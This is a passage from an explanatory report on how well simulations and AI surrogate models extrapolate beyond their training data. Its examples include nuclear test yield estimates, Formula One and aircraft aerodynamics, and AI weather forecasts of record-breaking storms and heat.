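The models were also inaccurate outside the conditions they were trained on. One trained on a narrow range of yields was accurate within that range but severely wrong beyond it, so the researchers recommend training on a wider range than inspectors expect to need. Including the time since the test as an input improved some of the model's estimates, but they warn that a wrong value from inspectors would make it less accurate than no value at all. A wrong value of this kind, for the geology of Semipalatinsk, was central to the Soviet dispute.

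False alarms could again cause trouble. With a threshold of 10 kilograms, the model wrongly flagged 13 percent of 9-kilogram tests as violations and missed 2 percent of 13-kilogram ones. The CTBT, as the nuclear powers read it, forbids any self-sustaining chain reaction, whatever the yield, and knowing the yield does not always settle whether one took place. The researchers argue that a yield limit would be easier to verify. During the treaty negotiations, the United States at one point proposed a limit of 1.8 kilograms and Britain proposed 45, before both accepted zero.

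### Conventional explosions as stand-ins

The alternative to simulated data is to measure real, non-nuclear explosions. In the tunnel experiment of 30 September 2026, NNSA set off conventional explosives in Nevada along with radiotracers, radioactive substances whose spread scientists can follow. Instruments recorded ground motion, low-frequency sound, electromagnetic signals and the weather, and samplers collected chemicals and the tracers. The agency says the data will help validate its models and refine its detection algorithms.

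A planned explosion has an advantage over almost any foreign test for checking a model's predictions, because the scientists measuring it know its time, location and energy release. When several kinds of instrument record the same explosion, scientists can also check one method against another, as Evernden and Marsh did with P waves and Rayleigh waves.

Conventional explosives release their energy more slowly than a nuclear device and produce no fission products, so a model that passes this test has not been tested on everything it would have to recognise. The government misjudged tests in Kazakhstan because it relied on Nevada's geology, and a model calibrated in one Nevada tunnel will likewise need corrections before anyone applies it to other rock.

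The experiment also had a political purpose. NNSA linked it to a test that the United States says China carried out in 2020. China had earlier called that charge "entirely unfounded" and an attempt to invent excuses for new American tests (Singh, 2026, *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast*).

### The allegation against China

At the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva on 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, accused China of carrying out a nuclear explosive test on 22 June 2020 and of preparing others with yields in the hundreds of tons. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that the United States had never before directly accused China of violating its CTBT obligations. In 2019 it had expressed only "concerns".

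The CTBTO, the treaty's organisation in Vienna, replied the same day. It said its network had detected no event "consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion" at that time, and that more detailed analysis had not changed this finding (CTBTO, 2026).

Eleven days later the State Department gave more detail. Assistant Secretary Christopher Yeaw said a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at China's Lop Nur test site, about 450 miles away. WBHM's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* quotes him as saying there was "very little possibility" that it was anything but "a singular explosion".

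In a second, more cautious statement, the organisation confirmed that its network had picked up two very small events that day, 12 seconds apart (CTBTO, 2026). The network can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and these events were far below that level. The organisation said nobody could confidently assess their cause from this data alone. The positions it gave for the two events are nearly 60 kilometres apart, which is hard to reconcile with one explosion, although seismologists cannot locate such small events precisely.

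NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological foundation, also found a signal. The signal's P waves were strong compared with its shear waves, which shake the ground from side to side. Explosions often produce this pattern, but NORSAR said that natural earthquakes can too, especially in data from a single good station. NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the charge.

The public seismic evidence is therefore compatible with an explosion but much too weak to justify Yeaw's certainty. The United States may have other intelligence that it has not released. The question is also harder than the one about Soviet tests, where everybody agreed that there had been a nuclear explosion and disagreed only about its size. The old formula would not help much either, because Evernden and Marsh fitted their values to large explosions, and a magnitude of 2.75 is far below that range.

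Liang cites two experts at Lawrence Livermore who wrote in 2020 that records of past explosions at a known test site may let the network detect new ones there with yields of only a few tons or less. China tested at Lop Nur for more than thirty years, so such records exist for that site. Even if they help detect a small event, someone still has to show that it was nuclear.

Neither the United States nor China can demand an inspection of the other's sites under the CTBT because the treaty is not in force. Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026) quoted a September Wall Street Journal report that the administration was quietly holding talks with China about its growing arsenal, amid doubts about China's compliance with the test ban. By early October, the two sides were also discussing visits to each other's nuclear sites. Washington and Moscow had agreed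 to similar visits in 1988, after arguing for more than a decade over measurements made from far away.

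## Racing cars and aircraft designed by computer

Formula One limits physical testing, so its teams have to rely heavily on simulation. Engineers find out in public how accurate their simulations were, sometimes within minutes of a new car's first run, whereas governments rarely get to check their estimates of a foreign nuclear test. Race results are only a rough measure of a simulation's accuracy, because they also depend on engines, drivers and money.

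Computational fluid dynamics (CFD) simulates the flow of air. A program divides the air around a car or wing into millions of small cells and solves the equations of fluid flow across them. Turbulent air contains swirls so small and brief that calculating them would take too much computing time. Faster methods therefore calculate only the average flow and use an approximate model for the effect of the turbulence.

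### How Formula One limits testing

The sport's governing body, the FIA (2026), divides the year into six testing periods. In each period, the baseline allowance is 320 wind-tunnel runs and 2,000 new car shapes in CFD, and computing is also capped. The champions get 70 percent of the baseline and the team in tenth place gets 115 percent. A team can therefore simulate about six new shapes for every wind-tunnel run. Separate rules restrict track testing.

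Wind tunnel tests can't fully reproduce race conditions. The rules limit models to 60 percent of full size and air speed to 50 metres per second (180 km/h). Teams may raise and lower the model during a run, but only slowly.

### Virgin's car of 2010

Virgin Racing joined Formula One in 2010 with the sport's first car designed entirely by computer, according to RNZ's *Virgin Racing F1 launch their new car* (2010). Every other team used computational fluid dynamics (CFD) together with a wind tunnel. Virgin did without a tunnel largely for financial reasons. Motor Sport's *Who says F1 has tunnel vision?* puts the team's budget at £37.6 million. Nick Wirth, its technical director, said that even midfield teams spent £10–15 million on their tunnels, an amount equal to between a quarter and two-fifths of Virgin's budget.

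Wirth also had evidence for his method. He had developed a 2008 sports car for Honda with both CFD and a wind tunnel, and on the track it performed better than the tunnel had predicted and closer to what CFD had indicated. But that car had enclosed wheels, and Wirth called the move to a Formula One car's exposed wheels "a monumental task". He was therefore applying his method some way outside the conditions where it had worked.

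Virgin finished last of the 12 teams. Its second car, for 2011, was designed the same way. The team hoped to reach the second round of qualifying regularly, but it never started higher than the tenth row in the first six races. It then dropped Wirth, as Autosport's *Virgin parts company with Wirth* reports.

Pat Symonds, a former Renault engineering director who later reviewed the team's problems, had said in late 2010 that CFD was not as good as a wind tunnel for turbulent flow. Wirth replied that CFD was better, because a tunnel had no room for a second large model and so few teams, if any, tested a car in the wake of another. This doesn't fully answer Symonds, because a program can place one car behind another and still calculate the turbulence between them inaccurately.

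Virgin also had no independent check on its simulations until it built the car. A team with a wind tunnel can discover a bad prediction earlier by testing a scale model. Virgin unveiled the car on 3 February 2010 and planned to run it for the first time the next day.

It is hard to say how much CFD contributed to the failure, because press accounts report results and opinions but do not compare predicted and measured downforce, the force that presses a car onto the track. The other two new teams in 2010 finished just above Virgin, and none of the three scored a point. AIwire's *Virgin's CFD Experiment Loses Momentum* (2011) partly blames a fuel tank that was too small, which better aerodynamics would not have fixed. Pitpass doubted that Wirth's company would have done much better with a wind tunnel.

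CFD may have been the best use of the team's small budget. In *Virgin to rely on CFD again* (2010), team principal John Booth said that one mid-season upgrade would have cost six to eight times as much by conventional methods. The poor start to 2011 is stronger evidence against the method than the first season, because the team was no longer new, but it still had far less money than its leading rivals.

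### The bouncing cars of 2022

The 2022 rules made Formula One cars rely much more on air flowing under the floor. The air speeds up in the narrow gap above the track and its pressure falls, which sucks the car down. At the first pre-season test, in Barcelona, many cars bounced up and down at speed, which engineers call porpoising. The suction pulls the floor towards the track until the airflow beneath it stalls. The suction then weakens, the car rises, the flow recovers and the cycle repeats.

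Engineers had known about porpoising since similar cars raced about four decades earlier. MotoIQ explains why their routine simulations missed it. CFD usually calculates the flow around a car held at one height, and the cells may be too coarse when the gap under the floor becomes very small. Even accurate results at a series of heights would not show whether the car bounces, because that also depends on how quickly the airflow responds as the car moves, and on the springs and tyres.

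A wind tunnel would have struggled too. Under the current rules, a team may not change the model's height at more than the equivalent of 0.033 metres per second on a full-size car. Suppose a car moves 10 mm above and below its normal height five times a second. (The numbers are invented.) Its greatest vertical speed is:

2π × 5 × 0.010 = 0.31 metres per second

This is more than nine times the limit.

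Mercedes had expected some bouncing, but its technical director, Mike Elliott, said that none of the simulations had shown how severe it would be, according to GPblog's *Mercedes also factored in porpoising*. He added that modelling the bouncing in CFD would have taken a lot of computing, so Mercedes did not spend its limited allowance on it. The testing limits therefore explain part of the surprise, since a team with unlimited computing might have tried to model it.

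Some teams did better under the same limits. Red Bull's designer, Adrian Newey, said that there were "other ways" to predict porpoising, and his cars hardly suffered from it. RacingNews365's *How Ferrari planned for porpoising before pre-season testing* reports that Ferrari foresaw it during the design, although the team's simulator never showed it. But Ferrari's team boss, Mattia Binotto, told Speedcafe that "most of us at least underestimated the problem". Symonds, who by then worked for Formula One, said that it "was not on our radar, but we could have known" (Motorsport Week, 2023).

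Every team could thus have expected bouncing from general knowledge of the physics, just as an engineer knows that any spring has an elastic limit. Predicting how badly a particular car would bounce was harder. The teams learned quickly once the cars had run. Symonds said that most of them now understood how to control the bouncing, and he thought the FIA had overreacted when it intervened. The FIA raised the edges of the floors by 15 mm for 2023.

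### Why aircraft still need flight tests

Aircraft makers are free to test as much as they like, but tests are expensive. Computational fluid dynamics (CFD) has become established in designing aircraft for cruise, according to *HiLiftAeroML* (Ashton, Clark and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between NVIDIA, Boeing and the software company Cadence. Take-off and landing are harder to simulate because the wing's flaps and slats (movable surfaces at its rear and front edges) are extended, and air can separate from the wing instead of following its surface. The usual CFD methods are less reliable in these conditions, so manufacturers still depend on wind tunnels.

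Manufacturers would also like to replace some flight tests with certification by analysis, in which a company uses simulation to show a regulator that an aircraft meets a safety rule. Denham, Patil and colleagues attribute this interest to the rising cost of flight tests and the growing accuracy of CFD.

The US Federal Aviation Administration requires certification "by test or by analysis validated by test", according to an article in a magazine from Siemens, which sells simulation software. A manufacturer can therefore test some conditions in flight and calculate others, provided that measurements support the model where it is used. SAE International's *ARP7094 Recommended Practice for Using Modeling and Simulation for Certification of Aircraft* (2025) gives guidance on such evidence. SAE wrote it mainly for new kinds of aircraft such as air taxis, and it doesn't cover structural design.

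Flight tests remain because regulators ask about difficult conditions. A manufacturer may have to show, for instance, that an aircraft stays stable after losing an engine at a particular speed, height and angle of bank. Juan Alonso, who co-wrote a guide to certification by analysis for NASA in 2021, told Aerospace America that for many required scenarios the models are not accurate enough to replace flight testing, and that their margin of error is unknown. The second problem may be the bigger obstacle. Engineers can design for an error they know could reach 10 percent, as with the bridge cable, but they can't choose a sensible safety margin for an error of unknown size. Until they can, an airliner has to fly before it enters service. Mark Schneider had this precedent in mind when he compared untested warheads to unflown aircraft.

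A large set of simulations can be checked against very few measurements. Ashton and colleagues ran 1,800 simulations of an airliner with its flaps and slats extended, covering 180 shapes at ten angles to the oncoming air. They compared the calculated forces with wind-tunnel measurements for one landing configuration, at three angles, and checked some pressures on a related configuration. The agreement was reasonably good, but they warn that it doesn't establish the same accuracy for every shape. They also simulated wind-tunnel conditions rather than those of a full-size aircraft in flight.

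### What reactor regulators ask for

Reactor designers can't test everything at full size either, since nobody will deliberately cause a severe accident in a commercial power station to check a simulation. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long required data on the parts instead. If a new reactor relies on novel safety features, its designers must either provide enough data to assess the simulation codes over normal operation, disturbances and specified accidents, or test a prototype plant.

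Reactor designers who use realistic calculations of emergency cooling must also compare them with relevant experiments and account for the uncertainty. Much of this evidence comes from tests of single processes, such as how a hot fuel rod cools when water returns, and from tests of scaled-down versions of the whole cooling system. The scaled-down systems matter because tests of single processes can miss how the processes affect one another.

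### AI surrogates and unfamiliar shapes

Engineers now train surrogate models on the results of computational fluid dynamics (CFD) simulations, mainly for speed. *Ground-Wing* (Cenzato, Karch and colleagues, 2026) reports that simulating one racing-car wing took about nine minutes on 320 processor cores. A surrogate can answer in seconds or less. Formula One teams have another reason to want one. The FIA limits the number of shapes and the amount of computing that teams can use when solving the flow equations, but these limits don't cover machine learning applied to the results, which the rules class as later processing. A surrogate could therefore get more information out of each permitted simulation, although the rules forbid some ways of inferring how a new combination of shapes would perform.

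A designer needs predictions for shapes nobody has simulated yet. Four groups have measured how much accuracy surrogates lose on unfamiliar cases. Cenzato and colleagues, who include engineers from BMW and NVIDIA, trained six models on wings moving close to the ground and tested them on new wing profiles. Ashton and colleagues trained two models on their airliner simulations. *CarBench* (Elrefaie, Shu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on body styles left out of training. *Measuring and Improving Transfer of Neural Surrogates for Vehicle Aerodynamics* (Nerrise, Busch and colleagues, 2026) took five models trained on one family of cars and tested them on four other sets of vehicles.

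| Study | What was new in the test | Error on familiar cases | Error on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cenzato and colleagues, best model | Wing profile | 0.9% | 4.5% |
| Cenzato and colleagues, worst model | Wing profile | 14% | 38% |
| Ashton and colleagues | Flaps or slats set at larger angles | 4.5–5.2% | 4.6–5.8% |
| Ashton and colleagues | Wing at steeper angles to the air | 4.5–5.2% | 49–66% |
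| Elrefaie and colleagues, Transolver model | Car body style | 15% | 17–49% |
| Nerrise and colleagues | Vehicles from other datasets | 4–28% | 58–204% |

The first two rows give errors in drag, and the others give errors in pressure over the whole surface. A model that predicted zero pressure everywhere would have an error of 100 percent, and some of the models in the last row did worse. All the errors are measured against CFD, so they don't include the CFD's own errors in simulating real air.

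The racing-wing result is surprising because 11 of the 15 new profiles were simple averages of two profiles in the training data, so predicting their performance looks like interpolation. The best model's drag error still rose fivefold, although its lift error rose only from 0.9 to 1.6 percent. Accuracy on familiar profiles was also a poor guide to accuracy on new ones. The model that ranked second for drag on familiar profiles, with an error of 3 percent, ranked fifth of six on the new profiles, with 19 percent.

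In the airliner tests, the models lost little accuracy on shapes outside the training range. They failed when trained on shallow angles and tested on steep ones, at which the air often separates from the wing. In that case, their lift predictions were worse than guessing the average every time. As with the spring, a physical effect largely absent from the training data dominated. A surrogate's reliability therefore depends less on how much a shape differs from the training shapes than on whether the air flows around it as it did in the training data.

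The two car studies are harder to interpret. In Elrefaie and colleagues' tests, the 17 percent error came from a model trained on 5,374 cars and the 49 percent error from one trained on 2,231, so the amount of data may matter as much as the body style. Nerrise and colleagues' data for other vehicles came from different CFD programs, with different turbulence models, scales and air speeds, so shape can't account for the whole loss of accuracy.

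Nerrise and colleagues also tried to repair the models by retraining them on ten simulations of the new vehicles. In one case this cut the error on the new cars from 102 to 20 percent, but raised it on the original cars from 4 to 35 percent. Mixing some of the old simulations into the retraining kept the error on the original cars to 10 percent. In 23 of 40 comparisons, ordinary retraining did worse than training a new model from scratch on the same ten simulations, so what a model had learned from one kind of car often helped little with another.

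More encouragingly, *High-Fidelity Aerostructural Dataset of Transonic Wings in Cruise Conditions* (2026) reports that its aerodynamic models generalised well to wing shapes and flight conditions outside the training data. These results are for cruise, where conventional CFD is also best established.

Ordinary design work may test a surrogate model more severely than a random sample of new shapes does, because a search for a better design tends to move away from existing ones. *Surrogate-Newton coupling enables fast and reliable steady CFD for out-of-distribution geometries* (2026) measured this for wing sections that a computer generated while searching for improvements. These were typically about 35 times as far from the nearest training shapes as randomly chosen test shapes were. The paper's method couples the surrogate to a conventional solver, so that the equations of fluid flow still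 constrain the answer when the training data no longer help.

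## Weather models and storms stronger than any in their training data

The surrogates for airliner wings failed at steep angles, where the air flowed in ways that their training data hardly covered. Weather researchers created a similar gap on purpose by deleting strong tropical storms from an AI weather model's training data. They trained the model from scratch and compared its forecasts with real strong storms. They could measure what the model lost because they still had the deleted data.

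Conventional weather models solve equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture. Most AI weather models instead learn from decades of past weather to predict how the atmosphere will change over the next few hours, then repeat that step to forecast days ahead. Their usual training data is ERA5, a blend of past observations and simulation from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Once trained, AI models run at least ten thousand times faster than conventional ones, and they often forecast ordinary weather more accurately.

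It is unclear whether an AI weather model could forecast a storm stronger than any in its training data. Weak and strong hurricanes obey the same physics, so a model that had learned the physics from weak ones could forecast strong ones too, but a model that had learned only how past storms behaved might fail.

### Training without strong storms

*Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether FourCastNet, an early AI weather model from the chip company NVIDIA, could predict storms stronger than any in its training data. The training data were snapshots of the global atmosphere from 1979 to 2015. Because stronger storms have lower air pressure at their centres, the researchers removed every snapshot in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa). This removed a quarter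 of the data, including roughly all tropical storms of Category 3 to 5 on the five-step hurricane scale.

A model trained without the strong storms might do worse simply because it had less data. The researchers therefore made a control set by removing a random quarter of the snapshots, with the same mix of seasons, while keeping every strong storm. In each of two further sets, they removed strong storms from only one ocean.

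| Training set | What the researchers removed | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Nothing | Fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
| No strong storms | Snapshots with strong tropical storms anywhere (25% of the data) | Far too weak |
| Random control | A random 25%, keeping all strong storms | About as good as with the full set |
| No strong Pacific storms | Snapshots with strong storms in the tropical Western Pacific | Some skill in the Western Pacific |
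| No strong Atlantic storms | Snapshots with strong storms in the tropical North Atlantic | Some skill in the North Atlantic |

They trained five models on each set from different random starting points, 25 in all, so that the result would not depend on one lucky or unlucky run. Each model took about a week to train on four specialised processors.

The researchers tested the models on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. They counted a storm as Category 5 if its pressure in ERA5 stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours. More than 20 storms reached Category 5 in that period, but ERA5 shows many of the strongest storms as weaker than they were. For each storm, the researchers ran every model from 51 slightly different starting conditions, which gave 255 forecasts per storm for each training set.

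One test case was Hurricane Lee in 2023, whose winds increased by 85 miles per hour within a day. The models trained on the full set and the random control predicted this strengthening about a day late, and almost all of their forecasts reached Category 5. The models trained without strong storms predicted in all 255 cases that Lee would start to weaken at once. In their forecasts it then strengthened again very slowly, and its pressure stayed above 980 hPa for all five days, while in ERA5 it fell to about 960 hPa.

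The results were similar for all 20 storms. When the forecasts began a day before a storm's pressure fell to 988 hPa, the models trained without strong storms had some success on the first day, but after that the forecast storms almost stopped strengthening. When the forecasts began a day after the storm passed 988 hPa, it was already stronger than any tropical storm in the training data, and the models forecast that it would weaken. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the calculation had become unstable and was about to break down.

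Nothing in these forecasts showed that they were wrong. Forecasters often judge uncertainty by running a model many times and seeing how much the results differ, but for Lee all 255 runs made the same mistake. In an article for applied mathematicians, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues write that such a model will "confidently predict mild conditions when a catastrophe is approaching".

Ordinary validation would not have revealed the problem. The models trained without strong storms did about as well as the others on global weather and on Category 1 and 2 storms. They even forecast the paths of Category 5 storms about as well, because a storm's path depends mostly on large-scale winds that are not unusual. Similarly, the straight line fitted to the spring passed every test within the measured range.

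### Why only some other storms helped

The training set without strong tropical storms still contained many pressures below 988 hPa, because storms outside the tropics often get that low. These storms did not help the model, and Sun and colleagues think this is because the two kinds of storm work differently. A tropical storm gets its energy from water vapour condensing in rising air, and its strongest winds circle close to the centre. A storm outside the tropics gets its energy from the contrast between warm and cold air. In the tropics, winds get markedly stronger as the pressure falls below about 1,000 hPa, but farther from the equator low pressure quite often comes with light winds. The model uses wind, temperature and humidity as well as pressure, so training on similarly low pressures was not enough.

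Training on strong tropical storms from another ocean did help. When such storms were removed from only the Western Pacific or only the North Atlantic, the models predicted that every test storm in that ocean would strengthen, and many of the predicted pressures were well below 970 hPa. For three of the 13 Western Pacific storms, the forecasts were about as good as those from models trained on all the data. This surprised the researchers, because the input data implicitly contain the location, so a model could have learned separate rules for each ocean. Deleting the most obvious examples may therefore not remove an ability if similar ones remain, which matters to AI developers who remove dangerous biological data from training.

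The models trained on all the storms had not learned all of the physics. Above the lowest layer of air, the winds around a tropical storm approximately satisfy this balance:

inward force from pressure = V² ÷ r + f × V

Here V is the wind speed, r is the distance from the storm's centre, and f depends on the Earth's rotation and the latitude. The storms in ERA5 satisfy this balance. Within about 200 kilometres of the centre, the forecasts did not, and the errors were about as large for the models trained on all the storms as for those trained without strong ones. The models trained on all the storms therefore forecast strong storms better without getting the balance right, so their advantage probably came from training on similar examples. Sun and colleagues also doubt that forcing a model to satisfy the balance would be enough to make it forecast storms stronger than any in its training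 data.

The way the researchers removed the storms may have exaggerated the failure. They also deleted the two snapshots before each fall below 988 hPa. The storms left in the training data near that pressure were mainly those about to stop strengthening, so the models could have learned that storms level off there. Any weather archive has a little of this bias, since even its strongest storm eventually weakened, but deliberate removal makes it much larger. However, the models still forecast stronger storms in one ocean after the same kind of deletion there.

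The experiment also covered only one AI model and one kind of weather. Sun and colleagues expect other AI weather models to have the same limitation, because those models learn in much the same way, but did not test this.

### Dubai's record rain

In April 2024, a storm dropped 144 mm of rain on Dubai's airport, about a year and a half's worth, according to *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates* (Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier). *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) examines how two AI models forecast the storm. In ERA5, rainfall averaged over an area 100 kilometres across peaked at 60 mm in 12 hours, while the highest value for that area in the training data was 33 mm.

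Google DeepMind's model GraphCast forecast a peak of 55 mm five days ahead and about 41 mm eight days ahead. Another AI model, FuXi, got the timing and location right five days ahead but forecast only about 25 mm. ECMWF's conventional model also forecast the storm fairly accurately.

GraphCast's success may not have required extrapolation, because the researchers found many storms of the same type elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere training data, with as much rain or more. The largest produced 126 mm in 12 hours. The researchers call learning from such storms "translocation", the same kind of transfer that worked between oceans in the FourCastNet experiment.

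The evidence is weaker here, because retraining GraphCast without the similar storms would have cost too much. Instead, the researchers traced which parts of the world influenced its rain forecast for Dubai and found that they covered much of the globe. This shows that GraphCast could have learned from distant storms, but it doesn't prove that those storms explain the forecast.

GraphCast also underestimated extremes that were within the range of its training data. For five of the heaviest comparable storms from 2020 to 2023, which produced roughly 90 to 100 mm in 12 hours, its five-day forecasts peaked at only 30 to 60 mm. The researchers attribute part of this shortfall to blurring, because AI models tend to smooth out small-scale detail, which lowers the peaks. An AI model can thus underestimate an extreme event for reasons unrelated to extrapolation, which makes the evidence on weather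 records harder to interpret.

### Do AI models underestimate records?

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared the AI models GraphCast, FuXi and Pangu-Weather with ECMWF's conventional high-resolution forecast, HRES. They divided the world's land into small cells and looked for readings in 2020 that broke a cell's record since 1979 for that calendar month. ERA5 contained 162,751 such readings for heat, 32,991 for cold and 53,345 for wind, although a single heatwave can account for many of the heat readings.

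The AI models mostly beat HRES across all weather, but HRES was better on record-breaking events at almost every forecast length. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they were, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which an event broke the record. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models behave as if they had a soft upper limit near the most extreme value in the training data. Co-author Sebastian Engelke said in a press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026) that physics-based models "remain indispensable" for the most extreme events.

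Much of the later criticism concerns a statistical effect. AI models of this kind learn to minimise their squared error, so each forecast is close to the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose that on a certain kind of day the temperature is equally likely to reach 37, 38, 39, 40 or 41°C, and that the record is 39.5°C. By squared error, the best single forecast is the average, 39°C. The table compares this forecast with one that is always 41°C.

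| Days included | Average outcome (°C) | Average error of the 39°C forecast | Average error of the 41°C forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| All days | 39 | 0 | +2 |
| Days above 39.5°C | 40.5 | −1.5 | +0.5 |
| Days above 40.5°C | 41 | −2 | 0 |

On record days the best forecast is too low, and the error grows as the threshold rises. The forecaster who always says 41°C looks excellent on those days, although this forecast is 2°C too high on average and raises a false alarm on three days out of five. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, derive the general rule. For a perfect forecast of the average:

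average error on selected days = average of all possible outcomes − average of those above the threshold

The result is negative whenever outcomes can fall on both sides of the threshold, because the selection discards the lower outcomes. Raising the threshold makes it more negative or leaves it unchanged. An error that grows with the size of the record therefore doesn't prove that the model has an upper limit. But the rule doesn't exclude one, since a model with a limit would produce the same pattern.

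HRES has an advantage in such a comparison because it simulates a single possible future rather than averaging over many. Its peaks therefore stay sharp, even when they occur in the wrong place or at the wrong time.

Zhang and colleagues knew about this problem, so they also compared forecasts on cases where both GraphCast and HRES had predicted a record, whether or not one occurred. HRES still did better. That comparison checked forecasts against ECMWF's operational analysis, which is the estimate of current conditions that HRES starts from. When Van Velthoven and colleagues ran a similar check at a coarser resolution, HRES again did better on heat when judged against the operational analysis, but the AI models did better when judged against ERA5.

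The choice of dataset affects HRES's measured error far more than GraphCast's. In the same study, GraphCast's typical error on heat records two days ahead was 1.4°C against either dataset, while HRES's was 2.3°C against ERA5 and 0.9°C against the operational analysis. For wind records that actually occurred, HRES had the smaller error against both datasets, so the evidence that these AI models underestimate wind is stronger than the evidence on heat.

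### Missed records and false alarms

In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) tried to compare the models fairly by using the same statistical method to convert each model's single forecast into a range of probabilities. After this conversion, the AI models were usually more informative about extremes, including records, than the physics-based models. But the method fits the conversion to the same data it uses for scoring, so it measures how good a forecast could be after ideal calibration.

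Zhang then worked with some of the critics on *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which compared how HRES and three AI models, including Microsoft's Aurora, forecast record-breaking weather in 2022. The table shows how many records each model missed and how many it predicted that did not happen.

| Model | Heat records missed | False heat alarms | Wind records missed | False wind alarms |
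|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 62% | 62% |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 91% | 68% |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 90% | 36% |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 96% | 76% |

HRES performed best when the researchers scored only the record-breaking events that occurred, as Zhang and colleagues had done. When they used a score that penalised false alarms more heavily than misses, HRES did worse than all the AI models on longer forecasts. All four models' forecasts contained roughly similar amounts of information about extremes, although Pangu-Weather's had the least. A city that can open cooling centres cheaply may prefer HRES because it misses fewer records, but Aurora may be more useful if each alarm means an expensive evacuation.

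### Forecasting a range of outcomes

An ensemble is a set of forecasts that together describe the range of possible outcomes. In the invented example, a good ensemble would give a 40 percent chance of a record, even though the average forecast stayed below it. Zhang and colleagues tested only single forecasts. They thought AI ensembles would probably have similar trouble with records because they learn from the same data. Physics World reports that the team has since begun testing AI ensembles.

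Two studies from October 2026 found otherwise for heat. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) compared two AI ensembles with ECMWF's conventional one for 2022. Between 39 and 45 percent of heat records, depending on the forecast length, were hotter than every forecast in the conventional ensemble, compared with 9 to 21 percent for the AI ensembles.

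Even twelve hours ahead, every forecast in the conventional ensemble was below the temperature London reached in the July 2022 heatwave, while the AI ensembles gave substantial probability to temperatures near it.

Part of the conventional ensemble's problem was poor calibration. When Wessel and colleagues corrected this statistically using the ensemble's 2018 and 2019 forecasts, the share of records it completely missed fell to between 9 and 16 percent. The AI ensembles still did better on scores that count both misses and false alarms.

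These results come from comparing the forecasts with the operational analysis. When the researchers used ERA5 instead, the AI ensembles no longer had a consistent advantage. They did better again when compared with measurements from 5,778 weather stations, but by a smaller margin. About half of the station records were higher than every AI forecast, while 62 to 63 percent were higher than every forecast from the conventional ensemble.

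Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four AI ensembles with the conventional one on heat, cold and wind, using a score that penalises both missed records and false alarms. In forecasts two days ahead, all four AI systems scored better than the conventional ensemble on heat, by 18 to 34 percent, and on cold, by 34 to 41 percent. On wind, three scored 16 to 19 percent better, but the smallest, GenCast-mini, scored 29 percent worse.

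They then raised the threshold to temperatures and winds far above the record. The advantage for heat grew to between 55 and 62 percent. The advantage for wind shrank, and in ten-day forecasts only one of the four systems still outperformed the conventional ensemble.

Much of the AI systems' growing advantage for heat came from raising fewer false alarms. Only 28 readings in the year went that far beyond a heat record, and the conventional ensemble had predicted such readings more than eight times too often. On those 28 readings, the full forecasts of one AI system, WeatherNext 2, were 18 percent worse than the conventional ensemble's. The study is good evidence that AI ensembles estimate the risk of record heat better overall, but it has too few cases to show that they predict the most extreme heat better when it happens.

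### Local records and storms absent everywhere

These studies all define a record as the highest or lowest value for a given place and calendar month. Britain first reached 40°C in July 2022, which was a record there but is an ordinary summer temperature in many hotter countries. A January day can break a January record at a temperature that would be cool for July in the same place. The training data may therefore contain many similar cases from other places or months. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026), a review, makes the same point about Dubai's rain.

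The studies by Zhang, Van Velthoven, Wessel, Biegert and their colleagues show that AI ensembles can forecast many cases of record-breaking local weather, particularly heat, at least as well as the best conventional ensemble. Because the studies are about local records, they can't show how well AI models would forecast a kind of event that appears nowhere in the training data. Wessel and colleagues state that their results do not rule out limits to extrapolation, and they leave open whether AI models can forecast tropical cyclones beyond the historical record.

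The FourCastNet experiment does address events missing everywhere in the training data. Some underestimation was to be expected because its 20 test storms were chosen for being extreme. That selection can't explain the difference between models, though, because the models trained on the full set and the random control were tested on the same storms and did much better. Nobody in these studies has retrained an AI ensemble without strong storms. An ensemble might give an unseen storm a small probability, or all of its forecasts might be too weak, as happened with Hurricane Lee.

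Weather agencies use AI hurricane forecasts routinely because the models they rely on had strong storms in their training data. The US National Hurricane Center began working with Google DeepMind on AI forecasts in 2025.

*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three AI ensembles on 178 tropical cyclones. The two operational ones outperformed ECMWF's conventional ensemble, and their advantage was larger near cyclones than globally. However, the range of storm strengths they produced stayed close to that in ERA5, even after further training on ECMWF's operational analysis. ERA5 makes the strongest storms too weak, so the two ensembles may have inherited this bias.

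Giving more weight to rare events during training can't help with an event that is absent from the training data. Sun and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both suggest using conventional models to simulate stronger events and adding these to the training data. Fast AI forecasts could pick out the simulations most likely to develop into an extreme event, so that researchers spend computing time only on those.

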